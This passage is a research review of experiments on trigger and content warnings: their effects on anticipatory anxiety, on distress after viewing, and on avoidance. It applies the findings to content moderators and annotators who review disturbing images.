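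The main measure was the startle reflex. People blink at a sudden loud noise, and they blink harder when they are anxious. The researchers played bursts of noise through headphones and recorded the blinks with electrodes under the eye. In the shock group, blinks between the shapes were weakest in safe blocks, stronger in predictable blocks and strongest in unpredictable blocks. Volunteers' ratings of their anxiety showed a similar pattern. When a signal was reliable, people were calmer while it was off than when shocks were unpredictable, though still more anxious than when they faced no threat. When the shape appeared in a predictable block, blinks became stronger, much as anxiety rises after a content warning.

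Volunteers showed no more startle during blocks with unpredictable air blasts than during blocks with predictable ones. They rated the blasts as less unpleasant than the shocks (1.8 compared with 2.8 on a five-point scale), so predictability may matter only when the event is unpleasant enough. Grillon and colleagues also suggested that predictability might matter only for pain, and noted that earlier experiments with disturbing pictures had found no effect. If it does matter only for pain, the finding with shocks would have little relevance to people who review images.

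Measures that were not sensitive enough could also explain the earlier results. In Grillon and colleagues' experiment, heart rate and sweating were also poor at distinguishing predictable from unpredictable shocks.

### From shocks to pictures

In *Defensive motivation and attention in anticipation*, Nelson and Hajcak (2017) ran a similar test on 76 students, using both shocks and photographs of threats and mutilation. In predictable blocks, a five-second countdown appeared four times, and a picture or shock came each time it reached 1. In unpredictable blocks, the countdown still appeared but did not indicate when a picture or shock would come. After each version of the task, the students rated how anxious they had felt, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

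| Average anxiety (1 to 7) | No threat | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pictures, between countdowns | 1.33 | 2.52 | 3.44 |
| Pictures, during countdowns | 1.49 | 2.61 | 3.49 |
| Shocks, between countdowns | 1.27 | 3.08 | 4.65 |
| Shocks, during countdowns | 1.44 | 3.69 | 4.71 |

Predictability reduced anxiety about pictures too. Between countdowns, the possibility of an unpredictable picture raised anxiety by 2.11 points compared with no threat. A reliable countdown removed 0.92 points of that increase, or 44%. The reduction for shocks was similar, at 46%, although the students were less anxious about pictures overall. The startle reflex was also stronger with unpredictable pictures than with predictable ones. These results make it unlikely that predictability matters only for pain.

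However, one result doesn't fit the safety-signal hypothesis well. If the absence of a countdown signalled safety, students should have felt calmer between countdowns than during them. With shocks, their anxiety fell from 3.69 during countdowns to 3.08 between them. With pictures, it hardly changed (2.61 and 2.52), even though no picture could appear between countdowns. Nelson and Hajcak suggest that students kept wondering what the next picture would show, because every picture was different whereas every shock was the same. An annotator is in a similar position, because knowing when the next disturbing item will come doesn't tell them what is in it.

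Brain scans provide less support. *A high-resolution fMRI investigation of BNST and centromedial amygdala activity* measured activity in two small brain regions while 28 people waited for pictures. Grillon and colleagues expected sustained anxiety to show up in one of these regions, the BNST. It was more active before negative pictures than before neutral ones, but predictable timing made no significant difference in either region. A sample of 28 could easily miss a modest effect, so this result weakens the case but doesn't refute it.

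Predictability may matter more to people who are already unwell. In Grillon, Pine and colleagues' *Increased Anxiety During Anticipation of Unpredictable Aversive Stimuli in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, patients with PTSD were more anxious than usual while waiting for unpredictable events, though the study had only 16 of these patients. If the result also holds for disturbing images, moderators with PTSD would have more to gain from reliable warnings than the healthy students in most of these experiments.

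### Knowing what is coming

In *Uncertainty during Anticipation Modulates Neural Responses to Aversion* (2009), Sarinopoulos, Grupe and colleagues tested uncertainty about what would appear rather than when. As UW–Madison's *Future angst?* describes, 36 students lay in a brain scanner and saw a symbol before each picture. A circle meant the picture would be neutral (a chair, for example), an X meant it would be disturbing (a badly wounded person, for example), and a question mark meant it could be either.

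The insula and the amygdala, two brain regions involved in emotion, responded more strongly to a disturbing picture after a question mark than after an X. The students had seen equal numbers of neutral and disturbing pictures, but nearly 75% of them overestimated how often a question mark had preceded a disturbing one. A vague warning might similarly lead annotators to overestimate how much disturbing material a task contains.

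The university presented the study as evidence that uncertainty makes a bad event feel worse. A scan can't show this, because greater activity in these regions doesn't necessarily mean greater distress. Nelson and Hajcak's recordings of electrical activity in the brain also suggest that any effect of uncertainty on the response to the picture itself may be brief. Unpredictable pictures produced a larger response between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after they appeared, but there was no difference over the next 0.4 seconds.

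### How far a warning label resembles a laboratory cue

Everyone in these experiments knew that something unpleasant might happen. In Nelson and Hajcak's unpredictable blocks, the screen displayed the text "unpleasant picture at any time", and in Sarinopoulos and colleagues' experiment, students knew from a question mark that the next picture might be disturbing. These were also warnings, but less precise than the countdown and the X. The experiments therefore compared precise warnings with vague ones. They can't show that a warning is better than none, because no participant was caught unwarned like the editor who walked into the office and saw a photograph of a dead child.

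The laboratory results are more useful for choosing between types of warning. A task-level warning that some items may be disturbing leaves an annotator much like a student who knows that a picture could appear at any time. The trigger warning that Gainsburg and Earl (2018) give as an example covers an "article or section, or pages it links to", so readers learn the subject but not where they will encounter it. An item-level warning is closer to the countdown or the X. If the laboratory results apply to review work, a reliable warning on each disturbing item should leave people calmer between those items. A single notice at the start could make them anxious without indicating when they can relax.

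When items are flagged individually, the absence of a warning can signal safety only if workers can trust the warnings. The laboratory countdown was always right, but software and colleagues will miss some disturbing items. A worker who has twice opened an unflagged file and found a killing will probably stop treating unflagged files as safe. Too many false alarms would also reduce the benefit by leaving fewer unflagged items, as would a high share of harmful items in the task.

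The tasks also differed. Nelson and Hajcak showed each picture for one second, and the students did not have to make decisions about it. An annotator may need to study an image for much longer and look closely at the details that make it disturbing. Advance notice could then be more valuable, because there is more to prepare for, or less valuable, because the worker has to concentrate on the image anyway. The laboratory experiments don't show which is more likely.

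Willems and colleagues' film experiment used warnings much more like those on a real task. In the three days after the film, people who had read the vague warning had significantly more intrusive memories than those who had read the detailed one. The researchers suggest that the vague warning put people on alert for a threat they couldn't identify, which made the memories come back more easily. They recommend that warnings specify both the content and the emotional reactions it may cause.

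This fits the idea that uncertainty is harmful, but it is weaker evidence that detailed warnings help. The control group, which saw only an age restriction, didn't have the extra intrusions either, and overall distress did not differ significantly between the groups. The detailed warning also didn't make people calmer before the film. Because each person watched only one film, the experiment couldn't show whether reliable warnings help people relax between disturbing items.

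## Whether warned people react less to the material

On average, content warnings make almost no difference to how upset people feel after seeing the material. Psychologists have tested this with stories, photographs and films, on students, online workers and trauma survivors. Adding instructions on how to cope has reduced distress, but only in short experiments.

### Why a warning could help or hurt

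A warning might help by giving people time to manage an emotion before it builds up. A moderator who knows that a video shows a stabbing could remember beforehand that the attack is over and that they can't change it. In *Trigger warning* (2018), Bellet, Jones and McNally mention another possible benefit. Physical signs of anxiety frighten people more when they don't expect them, so a warned person may find a racing heart less alarming. Warnings could also work like a placebo, because people who believe a warning protects them may pay less attention to their distress and report less of it.

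The same notice could make people's reactions worse. Sanson and Garry cite two older studies in which people found disturbing footage more upsetting if researchers had told them to expect it. They also cite an experiment in which people who heard that one of their experiences was especially negative later remembered it that way. An annotator who reads that an image is disturbing might remember it as worse than it seemed at the time. More negative memories tend to come back more often, and trying to push them away can make them return even more.

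Sevincer and colleagues asked German students how warnings would change their own reactions to material. About 31% expected a weaker reaction, 37% expected a stronger one, and 31% expected no change. If these expectations shape reactions, a warning could help some people and hurt others without changing the average reaction.

### Six experiments with stories and films

Sanson, Strange and Garry ran six experiments with a combined final sample of 1,394 people. Two used psychology students in New Zealand, and four used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for short paid tasks. Of the participants in this research, those workers most closely resemble the crowdworkers who label data.

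The researchers told everyone that the study was about writing styles or learning, so people in the unwarned group did not expect anything unpleasant. Nelson and Hajcak's countdown experiment had no such group. In two experiments, the warned half read that a story contained violence and death. In the other four, they read that a video might contain graphic footage of a fatal car crash or violent domestic abuse, and that they might find it disturbing. The videos came from public information campaigns, and each had a harsher and a milder version. In the milder version of one video, a speeding driver narrowly escapes an accident that happens in the harsher version.

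Warned and unwarned people reacted almost identically to what they read or watched, even though between 81% and 97% of warned people remembered the warning, depending on the experiment. In one experiment, warned people also expected the film to be more negative, with an average rating of 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.15 for unwarned people.

| Measure (possible scores) | Warned minus unwarned | 95% interval | d |
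|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Negative mood (10 to 50) | 0.25 | −0.51 to 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Intrusions counted while reading | −0.27 | −0.88 to 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Rated frequency of intrusions (0 to 25) | −0.84 | −1.56 to −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Efforts to avoid the memory (0 to 40) | −0.50 | −1.45 to 0.45 | −0.05 |
| How negative the material seemed (1 to 7) | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.01 | −0.14 |

Two of these results favour warnings, with intervals that exclude zero. Warned people rated the material as slightly less negative and their intrusions as slightly less frequent. Sanson and Garry call both differences trivial and point out that therapy for PTSD reduces symptoms by about 1.6 standard deviations. That comparison is demanding because a warning takes seconds and therapy takes weeks. A better reason for doubt is that people who pressed a key at each intrusion recorded about the same number whether or not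 they had seen a warning.

Only 16 people across the six experiments quit right after seeing a warning, so the results don't simply reflect the most sensitive people leaving.

The content of the film affected negative mood far more than the warning did. People who watched the harsher version scored about 4 to 9 points higher on negative mood than people who watched the milder one, while the warning made a difference of a quarter of a point.

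### Whether opposite reactions cancel out

Bellet, Jones and McNally's 2018 experiment seemed at first to show that warnings affect different people in opposite ways. The participants were 270 Mechanical Turk workers with no history of trauma. They first read three mildly distressing literary passages, to measure their baseline anxiety, and then five neutral passages and five graphic ones, such as the murder scene in *Crime and Punishment*. Before each graphic passage, the warned group saw a notice that it contained disturbing content and might trigger an anxiety response, "especially in those who have a history of trauma". The other group clicked through a plain screen.

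On a scale from 0 to 100, the warned group's anxiety rose only about 1 point more than the other group's, a difference well within chance. But the effect varied with how strongly people believed that words can cause harm. Among people who believed this strongly, the warning raised anxiety by 5.9 points. Among people who believed it weakly, anxiety was 4.6 points lower with the warning, though this difference was not statistically significant. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from Sevincer and colleagues' survey if beliefs drove reactions.

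Later experiments did not support the idea that warnings affect people differently depending on whether they believe words can cause harm. In *Trigger Warnings and Resilience in College Students* (2020), Bellet, Jones and colleagues repeated the original experiment on 462 students without a history of trauma and found strong evidence against this idea. A similar experiment on trauma survivors also found evidence against it. So there is little reason to think, at least as far as this belief is concerned, that the average hides one group that warnings protect and another that they harm.

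In the student experiment, warnings increased anxiety about the graphic passages overall, though Bellet and colleagues describe the increase as small and temporary. Other researchers have found small differences in the opposite direction. Gainsburg and Earl's participants, for example, felt slightly less negative after reading essays with a warning.

Critics suggest that people who get used to warnings will rely on them and find unflagged material more shocking. This matters for annotation because software will fail to flag some disturbing items. The 2018 experiment also tested this concern by having everyone read another three mildly distressing passages, without warnings, at the end of the session. After adjusting for the baseline, anxiety was about 3.6 points lower in the group that had been warned earlier than in the other group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The result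 doesn't support the critics' concern, although a mild passage from a war memoir is a much smaller surprise than an unflagged video of a killing.

### Trauma survivors

An average across the general population could miss a benefit to trauma survivors. Of the 306 participants in Sanson and Garry's last experiment, 89% reported at least one potentially traumatic event, and 47% reported one that distressed them for a month or more.

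Within that 47%, 70 people watched a harsher film. Those who had seen a warning felt slightly worse afterwards (d = 0.19), but the interval ran from −0.28 to 0.66. An overlapping group of 58 people watched a harsher film that matched something they had been through, such as a serious car accident. Among them, warned people's negative mood was 2.4 points lower on average, with an interval from 7.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher. Sanson and Garry conclude that warnings have trivial effects even on the people they are meant for. Their data on these groups are too imprecise to establish that, because the second interval includes a reduction of 7 points, which is about as large as the difference between the harsher and milder films.

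Jones, Bellet and McNally's *Helping or Harming?* (2020) is a much better test. They randomly assigned 451 trauma survivors to read distressing passages from world literature with or without warnings. The warnings didn't help survivors in general, nor did they help those who reported a PTSD diagnosis, those whose questionnaire scores suggested PTSD, or those who read about the kind of trauma they had experienced. In their preprint, they say that the study "largely puts these questions to rest", which is reasonable for short texts, though questionnaires identify PTSD less reliably than clinical interviews do.

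The preprint also reports that warnings increased anxiety in people with more severe PTSD symptoms, though Jones and colleagues caution that the effect was small and that other studies still need to test it. If the effect is real, it would matter to employers of moderators, because about a quarter of the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' international survey scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD.

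Warnings also led survivors to see their trauma as more central to their life story. This worries Jones and colleagues because earlier research found that people who see their trauma this way tend to have more PTSD symptoms later. But they measured the change in the same session, and it may not last. The warning's wording may also have contributed to the change, because this kind of warning can single out people with a history of trauma. Jones and colleagues argue that even a plain description of content implies that survivors are fragile, since there would otherwise be no reason to give it. Their argument seems less convincing for an annotation task, where a worker might want to know about violent images for many reasons. Task designers can avoid part of the risk by not mentioning trauma survivors in the warning.

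### The pooled result

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet's 2023 meta-analysis combined experiments like these. According to The Mental Elf, they screened 236 abstracts after removing duplicates, read 20 studies in full and kept 12. They rejected studies that fell outside their narrow definition of a trigger warning or measured none of their chosen outcomes. All 12 were recent, so the result excludes the two older studies in which warnings made footage more upsetting.

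Nine of the 12 studies measured how people felt after seeing the material. Many experiments measured several feelings in the same people, such as fear and sadness. These results tend to rise and fall together, so treating them as separate experiments would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet therefore used a three-level model, which groups results by study.

According to Life in Mind, the preprint of January 2022 estimated an effect of d = 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.10, where positive numbers mean that warned people were more distressed. The abstract of the journal version, published in August 2023, also reports no effect on emotional reactions but doesn't give the numbers.

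The interval rules out a large average benefit or harm from the warnings in these experiments. In Sanson and Garry's experiments, negative mood after the harsher films had a standard deviation of about 8 points. On that scale, the interval runs from 0.4 points less distress to 0.8 points more. At the most favourable end, a randomly chosen warned person would be less distressed than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if warnings had no effect. The least favourable end is a quarter of the smallest effect that Sanson and Garry considered practically significant.

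Eleven of the 12 studies concluded that warnings were ineffective, and the other described competing benefits and risks. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet had run some of the leading experiments themselves, which might raise doubts about their independence, but Sanson and Garry's separate team reached the same conclusion. Journals' usual preference for striking results would also tend to exaggerate any effect, yet the published studies show hardly any.

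The pooled estimate is an average for brief warnings, most given once, with distress measured straight afterwards. It provides little evidence about warnings that come with training, or about people who read warnings every day for a year.

### Experiments since 2023

Newer studies have tested warnings that look more like those in annotation software. Instagram covers some distressing pictures with a blurred screen and a short warning, and users can click to reveal the image. *A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023) reports three studies of these screens. The screens made people anxious before they saw the images but didn't soften their reactions to them.

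One possible explanation is that a blurred screen reveals too little about the image. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) tested this by adding a short description of the hidden image. People who uncovered the image reported similar distress with or without the description. This comparison leaves out anyone who chose not to look, who may include some of the most sensitive people if the description put them off. However, most participants uncovered the image, which limits this bias. The description also didn't make people feel worse about the screen itself. An annotation platform could therefore describe an image to workers without upsetting them more, even if the description doesn't make the image easier to look at.

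Sanson and Garry suggested that warnings might need to target what people believe about their own symptoms rather than about the material. The detailed warning in Willems and colleagues' 2026 film experiment covered both the content and how people might react to it. According to Setionago, the three groups still had similar emotional responses at the end of the film. The vague warning left people less confident that they could cope with intrusive memories, which fits the larger number of intrusions they later had.

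People in all three groups, including the one that saw only an age restriction, said they felt respected and free to make their own decisions. The result therefore doesn't show that the warnings caused these feelings, though Setionago takes it as a sign that people appreciate warnings.

### Why anxiety doesn't become preparation

The simplest explanation for why warnings don't help is that people mostly don't use the time before the material appears to prepare, even if the warning makes them anxious. Supporters often say that warnings let people use coping strategies. In *Unprepared*, Bridgland, Barnard and Takarangi (2021) were the first to ask people what they thought they would do if they came across a trigger warning. Thinking about a warning did not prompt people to prepare.

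People can misjudge what they would do in an imagined situation, so evidence on actual behaviour is more convincing. PsyPost's *Study finds trigger warnings may not benefit those they intend to help* describes a separate experiment in which people who saw real warnings didn't pause to prepare themselves emotionally before going on to the material.

Most warnings also don't tell people how to prepare. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Bridgland still uses warnings in her own classes, but she tells students that the warnings won't change how they react and encourages them to take steps to manage their emotions. Unlike most participants in the experiments, some of the newsroom staff Dubberley and colleagues interviewed had already practised a method for doing this, so a warning was their cue to use it.

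### Warnings with coping instructions

*Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) tested whether instructions on a warning screen could help people prepare for the image behind it. In the first of two studies, researchers trained people to use distraction (thinking about something else) and reappraisal (thinking about the image in a way that makes it less upsetting). People then saw a series of negative images, each behind a blurred warning screen. Some screens told them to use distraction, some told them to use reappraisal, and some gave no instructions. People reported less distress after screens with either kind of instruction than after screens with none.

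Each person saw all three kinds of screen, so participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. People who have just been trained in reappraisal may also feel they ought to report less distress when a screen tells them to use it. The second study made the researchers' hopes harder to guess by randomly giving one group distraction instructions and the other group none. The group with instructions again reported less distress.

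This is the most promising sign that warnings could soften reactions. It also supports the explanation that people don't manage their emotions unless someone tells them how. But every screen in both studies carried a warning, so the experiments show that instructions help, not whether the warning itself does. The warning may still help by signaling when to start managing emotions.

Distraction would be hard to use in paid review, because an annotator can't judge whether a wound is real or whether a person in a picture is a child while thinking about a holiday. Reappraisal fits better because the worker can look closely at the image while remembering, for example, that labelling it may keep others from seeing it. Only the first study tested reappraisal, and its participants had already received training in it. A line of text at the top of a task may help less if the annotator has had no training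 or has already read the same line 200 times that day.

### Effects after two weeks

Almost all of these experiments end within an hour. One exception is a study by Bridgland and Takarangi, described in Flinders University's *Trigger warnings may prolong bad memories*. They asked 209 people, most of them women, to recall a negative event from their own lives and answer questions about it. Some first read a warning that recalling the event would be distressing. Two weeks later, everyone recalled their event again and answered the same questions.

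Bad memories generally became somewhat less distressing over the two weeks. But emotional impact, which the researchers measured with questions about problems such as trouble sleeping, fell less among people who had read the warning in the first session. Those people also didn't report using more coping strategies. The warning therefore seems to have slowed recovery a little without helping them.

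The result would be worrying if it held for review work, but it is tentative and needs confirmation. The researchers compared several characteristics, and warned and unwarned people differed mainly on one, emotional impact. The researchers had also planned to examine the effect of a second warning at the second session, but they changed the main analysis after a reviewer pointed out that the sample was too small for the full design.

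The situation also differs from opening a new image because participants recalled something that had happened to them, and the warning described how remembering it would feel. The closest equivalent at work might be a supervisor warning a moderator that talking about last week's video will be upsetting. Willems and colleagues' three-day diary is more relevant to new material. Participants had extra intrusions after a vague warning but not after a detailed one, so whether a warning causes lasting harm may depend on its wording.

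### How far the results apply to review work

The material in most of these experiments was much milder than the worst that moderators see. *Students with trauma are not more likely to be triggered when reading* (Hedrih, 2022) describes an experiment in which passages about physical and sexual assault caused US students little distress whatever type of warning they saw, so there was little for a warning to reduce. Sanson and Garry reply that their own harsher films caused enough distress for a warning to reduce. Unwarned people averaged between 20 and 23 on the negative mood scale after those films, well above the minimum of 10.

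That answers the concern about too little distress, but it doesn't show what happens with extreme material, because a score of 22 is an average of just over 2 out of 5 for each negative word. Sanson and Garry's data also weakly suggest that warnings help more when the material is worse. In all four film experiments, warned people had slightly lower negative mood after the harsher version. The combined difference is about 1 point, with an interval from roughly 2.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher. Warned people also rated their intrusions after these films about 1.5 points lower on the 25-point scale.

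This pattern is unreliable because it comes from singling out the films after seeing the results. Warned people felt slightly worse after the stories, which were also upsetting. When Sanson and Garry combined the stories with the harsher films, warnings again made little difference. Willems and colleagues found that warnings didn't reduce distress from a longer film with sexual violence and a fatal accident. Researchers cannot ethically show volunteers the most extreme material, such as real child sexual abuse, so it may remain unclear whether warnings help the workers who review it.

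Another limitation is that the pooled studies came mainly from Western countries, according to The Mental Elf. At least 93% of the people in each of Sanson and Garry's Mechanical Turk samples were US citizens, while many content moderators and annotators work in Kenya, India or the Philippines. Nothing in the evidence suggests that warnings would soften reactions there when they don't in the United States, but a warning can have a different purpose in another culture. For some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, seeing the name or image of someone who has died can violate a strongly held prohibition, and a warning lets them respect that prohibition whether or not it makes the image less distressing.

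The research on trauma survivors covers PTSD better than other conditions. Bridgland told the Association for Psychological Science that people with depression or eating disorders could react to warnings much as trauma survivors do. She also said she wants to study how mental illness interacts with warnings. Depression is especially relevant to reviewers because more moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' surveys scored above the cut-off for depression than for PTSD.

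Self-reports could also miss a physical benefit. Sanson and Garry cite research in which people had weaker bodily responses to an electric shock when they knew exactly when it would come, even though they rated it equally unpleasant. A warning directly before each image might similarly reduce a worker's physical reaction without changing their answers on a questionnaire.

Some supporters of trigger warnings object to judging them by how people feel afterwards. A reader commenting on the Association for Psychological Science's *The Following News Release Contains Potentially Disturbing Content* argues that they were never meant to "ease the blow". The reader writes that warnings began on message boards for survivors of sexual abuse, so that people could decide whether to read a post. Bellet and colleagues also trace warnings to online groups for survivors, but say they were meant to help people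 brace themselves as well as avoid posts. The experiments are a fair test of whether warnings help people brace themselves, but they can't show whether warnings help people decide whether to look, because they measure the reactions of those who went on to see the material.

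## Whether warnings lead people to look away or stop

Most people who see a content warning look at the material anyway, and in experiments they look about as often as people who get no warning. In a meta-analysis, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet estimated the effect of warnings on avoidance at d = 0.06 (interval −0.09 to 0.21), according to Life in Mind's summary of the preprint. The Association for Psychological Science reports that this estimate comes from five studies.

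It is unclear from the summary which way the scale runs, so a positive number could mean more avoidance or less, but the effect is small either way. If 12% of people would skip an image shown without a warning, a standard conversion from d to percentages suggests that the share who would skip it after a warning could be from about 9% to 17%. At most, five more people in every hundred would look away. Those five would matter a great deal if they were the people the image would hurt most, so several of these studies also examined whether people with trauma histories or mental health problems were more likely to avoid the material.

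Some accounts even suggest that warnings attract people. According to *Trigger warnings generate a 'pandora effect,' finds meta-analysis* (2023), a press release from Flinders University, warnings are more likely to increase views. The pooled interval includes zero, so it doesn't support that claim, though some individual studies do. In one that the British Psychological Society describes, people choosing between articles more often picked those with warnings.

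### Choosing another text or skipping an item

Avoidance takes more effort in some experiments than in others. People can avoid a blurred image by leaving it blurred, but to avoid a text they may have to ask for a different one.

Kimble, Flack and colleagues (2021), in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, assigned 319 US students a passage from Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* that describes physical and sexual assault. A written notice just before the passage offered them another of the same length from the same book, without such content. Students could switch anonymously and without penalty, yet 305 (95.6%) read the assault passage, including 126 of the 130 who had experienced physical or sexual assault and 41 of the 42 whose questionnaire scores suggested PTSD.

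Of the 14 students who switched, only six mentioned fear, unpleasantness or sadness. The most common reason was that the other passage seemed more interesting.

Every student knew from the consent form that the reading might involve assault, so the study had no unwarned group and can't show whether the warning changed anyone's choice. Kimble and colleagues also suggest that some students may have felt that switching meant not doing what the researchers had asked. Others may have skimmed the worst parts, and the researchers didn't reliably check how much of the passage students took in.

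Bridgland and Takarangi's experiment, which PsyPost covered, is a better test of the warning itself because half of its 199 participants saw no warning. Everyone first watched eight minutes of a film showing a violent sexual assault. They then looked at still images, with or without warnings, and could click "stop viewing" to return to a blank screen. 12% of participants used this option, and they weren't more likely to if they had seen warnings, were anxious or had a history of sexual assault.

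Even this comparison has a weakness, because after that film the unwarned group had good reason to expect more disturbing material. The button also hid an image only after the image had appeared, so using it measured whether people stopped looking, not whether they avoided looking at all.

In *Trigger warnings reduce appreciation of visual art, study finds*, Dolan (2025) describes an experiment in which 213 people each saw six paintings, some of them behind notices such as "content warning: sexual assault". Participants could skip any painting, but nobody did. With this sample size, the true share of people who would skip something could still be as high as about 1.4%. Paintings are also much milder than most of what moderators see. Dolan adds that people may not take a warning as a genuine invitation to opt out, which seems at least as likely in a paid task.

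### Blurred screens on Instagram

Instagram users can avoid an image behind a blurred warning screen just by scrolling past it. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, by Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, reports two studies of these screens. About 80% of people in the first study said they would uncover a screened image, and about 85% in the second uncovered one. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave the image covered.

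People might uncover a single screened image but soon stop if they came across more. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, therefore placed a series of screened images among neutral and pleasant pictures in a mock Instagram feed. Most people uncovered the first screened image they came to, and many kept uncovering more. Vulnerable people again behaved much like everyone else.

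Takarangi and colleagues give more detailed figures from the same project. Their 263 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, clicked through the feed for five minutes and came across about 20 screened images on average. Almost all participants (94.7%) uncovered at least one image, and 51.7% uncovered all of them. On average, participants uncovered 70.7% of the screened images they came across. Two wordings of Instagram's general warning produced the same behaviour.

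The blurred screens probably reduced exposure, although most people chose to look and Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) presents the earlier results as a failure. Participants left nearly 30% of the images covered, and they would presumably have seen all 20 if the feed had shown them uncovered. About 43% of participants uncovered some images and left others covered, and this group opened a little under half of the screens they saw. A blurred screen is a barrier as well as a warning, so blurring images by default could reduce exposure in annotation software too, even if the words on the screen have no effect. This depends on workers being able to do the task without uncovering every image.

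The researchers also excluded 34 of the 300 people they recruited for the five-minute study because those participants had uncovered images thinking the task required it, when it was optional. Paid annotators have much better reason to assume they must look, so a task designer who wants them to feel free to skip items would have to tell them so plainly.

### A week of ordinary browsing

People may behave differently when no researcher is involved. Bridgland, who ran many of the laboratory studies, told Dolan that taking part in one is "inherently coercive" (*Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, 2025). She, Moeck and Takarangi asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a daily diary for seven days, recording any trigger warnings they had seen on social media and whether they had looked at the content.

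Nearly half of the participants saw at least one warning during the week, and those people saw about four on average. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning*, nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still chose to view the content. That figure seems to be the share of people who looked at least some of the time, not the share of flagged posts that were viewed. Dolan reports that about 11% consistently avoided flagged content and more than a third always looked. The remaining people, roughly half, looked at some posts and avoided others, much like the people who opened only some of the blurred images.

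More than half of those who looked said they did so out of curiosity. Some who avoided a post weren't interested in it. Others wanted to avoid particular content, such as animal cruelty or death, and a few felt a post would overwhelm them or didn't suit their mood.

People with trauma histories or more symptoms of PTSD, depression or anxiety were no more likely to avoid flagged posts. This agrees with the laboratory findings, but the comparison included only people who had seen a warning, and there were fewer than 131 of them. With a group that small, the study could easily miss a correlation weaker than about 0.25. The diaries also relied on memory. People may forget a post they scrolled past more easily than one they opened, so the diaries may overstate how often people looked.

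The diary study shows that young adults usually look at flagged material when they are free not to. It did not measure how often the same people would have opened the same posts without a warning, so it can't show whether the warning made them more or less likely to look.

### What people expect warnings to do

Many people expect warnings to cause more avoidance than this. Sevincer and colleagues asked 198 German students how a trigger warning would affect their own behaviour and other people's.

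| Expected effect of a warning | On themselves | On others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoid the material | 48% | 71% |
| No influence | 30% | 9% |
| Approach the material | 22% | 20% |

Sevincer and colleagues conclude that these beliefs don't match the evidence well. That seems fair for the beliefs about others, but the 48% is harder to judge. Almost two-thirds of the people in the diary study who saw warnings avoided flagged content at least once, so a student who expects to avoid some of it may be right. The experiments cast doubt on a narrower belief, that warnings make people avoid material they would otherwise have looked at.

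People also predicted their behaviour well when the question was more concrete. In response to one such question, 80% said they would uncover a particular Instagram image, and 85% did so in the second study.

The gap between the two columns in the table may help explain why warnings are so popular. Among the same students, 83% wanted warnings before potentially upsetting material, although most expected a warning to make them feel worse beforehand. This would make sense if they think of warnings mainly as protection for other people. A task designer who thinks the same way could assume that a warning will keep sensitive workers away and be wrong about most of them.

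### Curiosity or indifference

People who look at material after a warning may be curious about what it hides, or they may have looked anyway. Designers could reduce curiosity by revealing more about the material, but that would make no difference to people who ignore warnings.

In Bridgland's curiosity account, people look at material after a warning to fill a gap in their knowledge. Warnings are often as short as "TW", so people know that something is there but not what it is. Psychologists use the term "Pandora effect" for this tendency to approach things marked as unknown and possibly unpleasant. Bridgland also describes a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which material becomes more tempting because it seems off-limits.

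Indifference doesn't explain all the evidence. Warnings make people anxious, so people aren't simply failing to notice them. In Simister (2024), *Beyond the blur*, people rated reasons for uncovering images and agreed most strongly with those about seeking information, such as eagerness to learn what the image was. But people don't always know why they clicked, and curiosity is an easy explanation to give afterwards.

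Simister's thesis also includes a more direct test of whether people uncover images to find out what is underneath. If they do, a short description on the screen should make them less likely to uncover the image, whereas it should make no difference if they are indifferent to the warning. People uncovered images more often when the screen gave no information about the content than when it did.

This is good evidence against complete indifference, but it doesn't prove the curiosity explanation. A description such as "injured child" may satisfy people's curiosity or put off those who don't want to see injured children. Researchers could separate these explanations by also describing harmless images hidden behind the same blur. If those descriptions also reduced clicking, people would probably have been clicking to find out what was hidden. If only the grim descriptions reduced it, people would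 be using them to avoid images they disliked.

Some people would probably still want to look, however precisely a warning described the material. *Choosing the negative* found that people preferred images of death, violence or harm in social scenes to neutral images. But they chose pictures of physical harm only about as often as neutral ones, and unpleasant pictures of nature less often. In a later experiment, *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, people read descriptions, including one of a soldier kicking a civilian in the head, before deciding what to view. Someone who wants to look after reading that is interested in the scene itself.

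### Specific and vague warnings

Soon after publishing the meta-analysis, its team argued in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* that rewording warnings probably wouldn't help, because vague and specific ones had produced similar results. Simister's findings are a reason to revise that view about avoidance. The meta-analysis had only five studies of avoidance, too few to compare wordings well, whereas Simister varied the amount of information on otherwise similar screens.

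In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens*, detailed descriptions made people more anxious, but brief ones did not. A few words about the content therefore seem to help some people look away with little distress, while a longer description can itself be upsetting.

Willems and colleagues do recommend detailed warnings, but theirs covered a whole film, and they measured reactions to it, not whether people chose to watch. A worker deciding whether to accept a batch might reasonably want that much information once, but probably not a paragraph about each of 200 images.

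Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?* similarly advises task designers to use plain, specific terms such as "graphic injuries" or "animal abuse", because a category alone doesn't give people enough detail to decide whether to take part. The experiments on blurred screens support the principle, but they tested people choosing whether to look at a picture, not whether to accept paid work.

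### Who stops and who carries on

Someone who looks at one flagged image may not be willing to look at a hundred more. The evidence on whether people continue is weak and comes mostly from people dropping out of studies.

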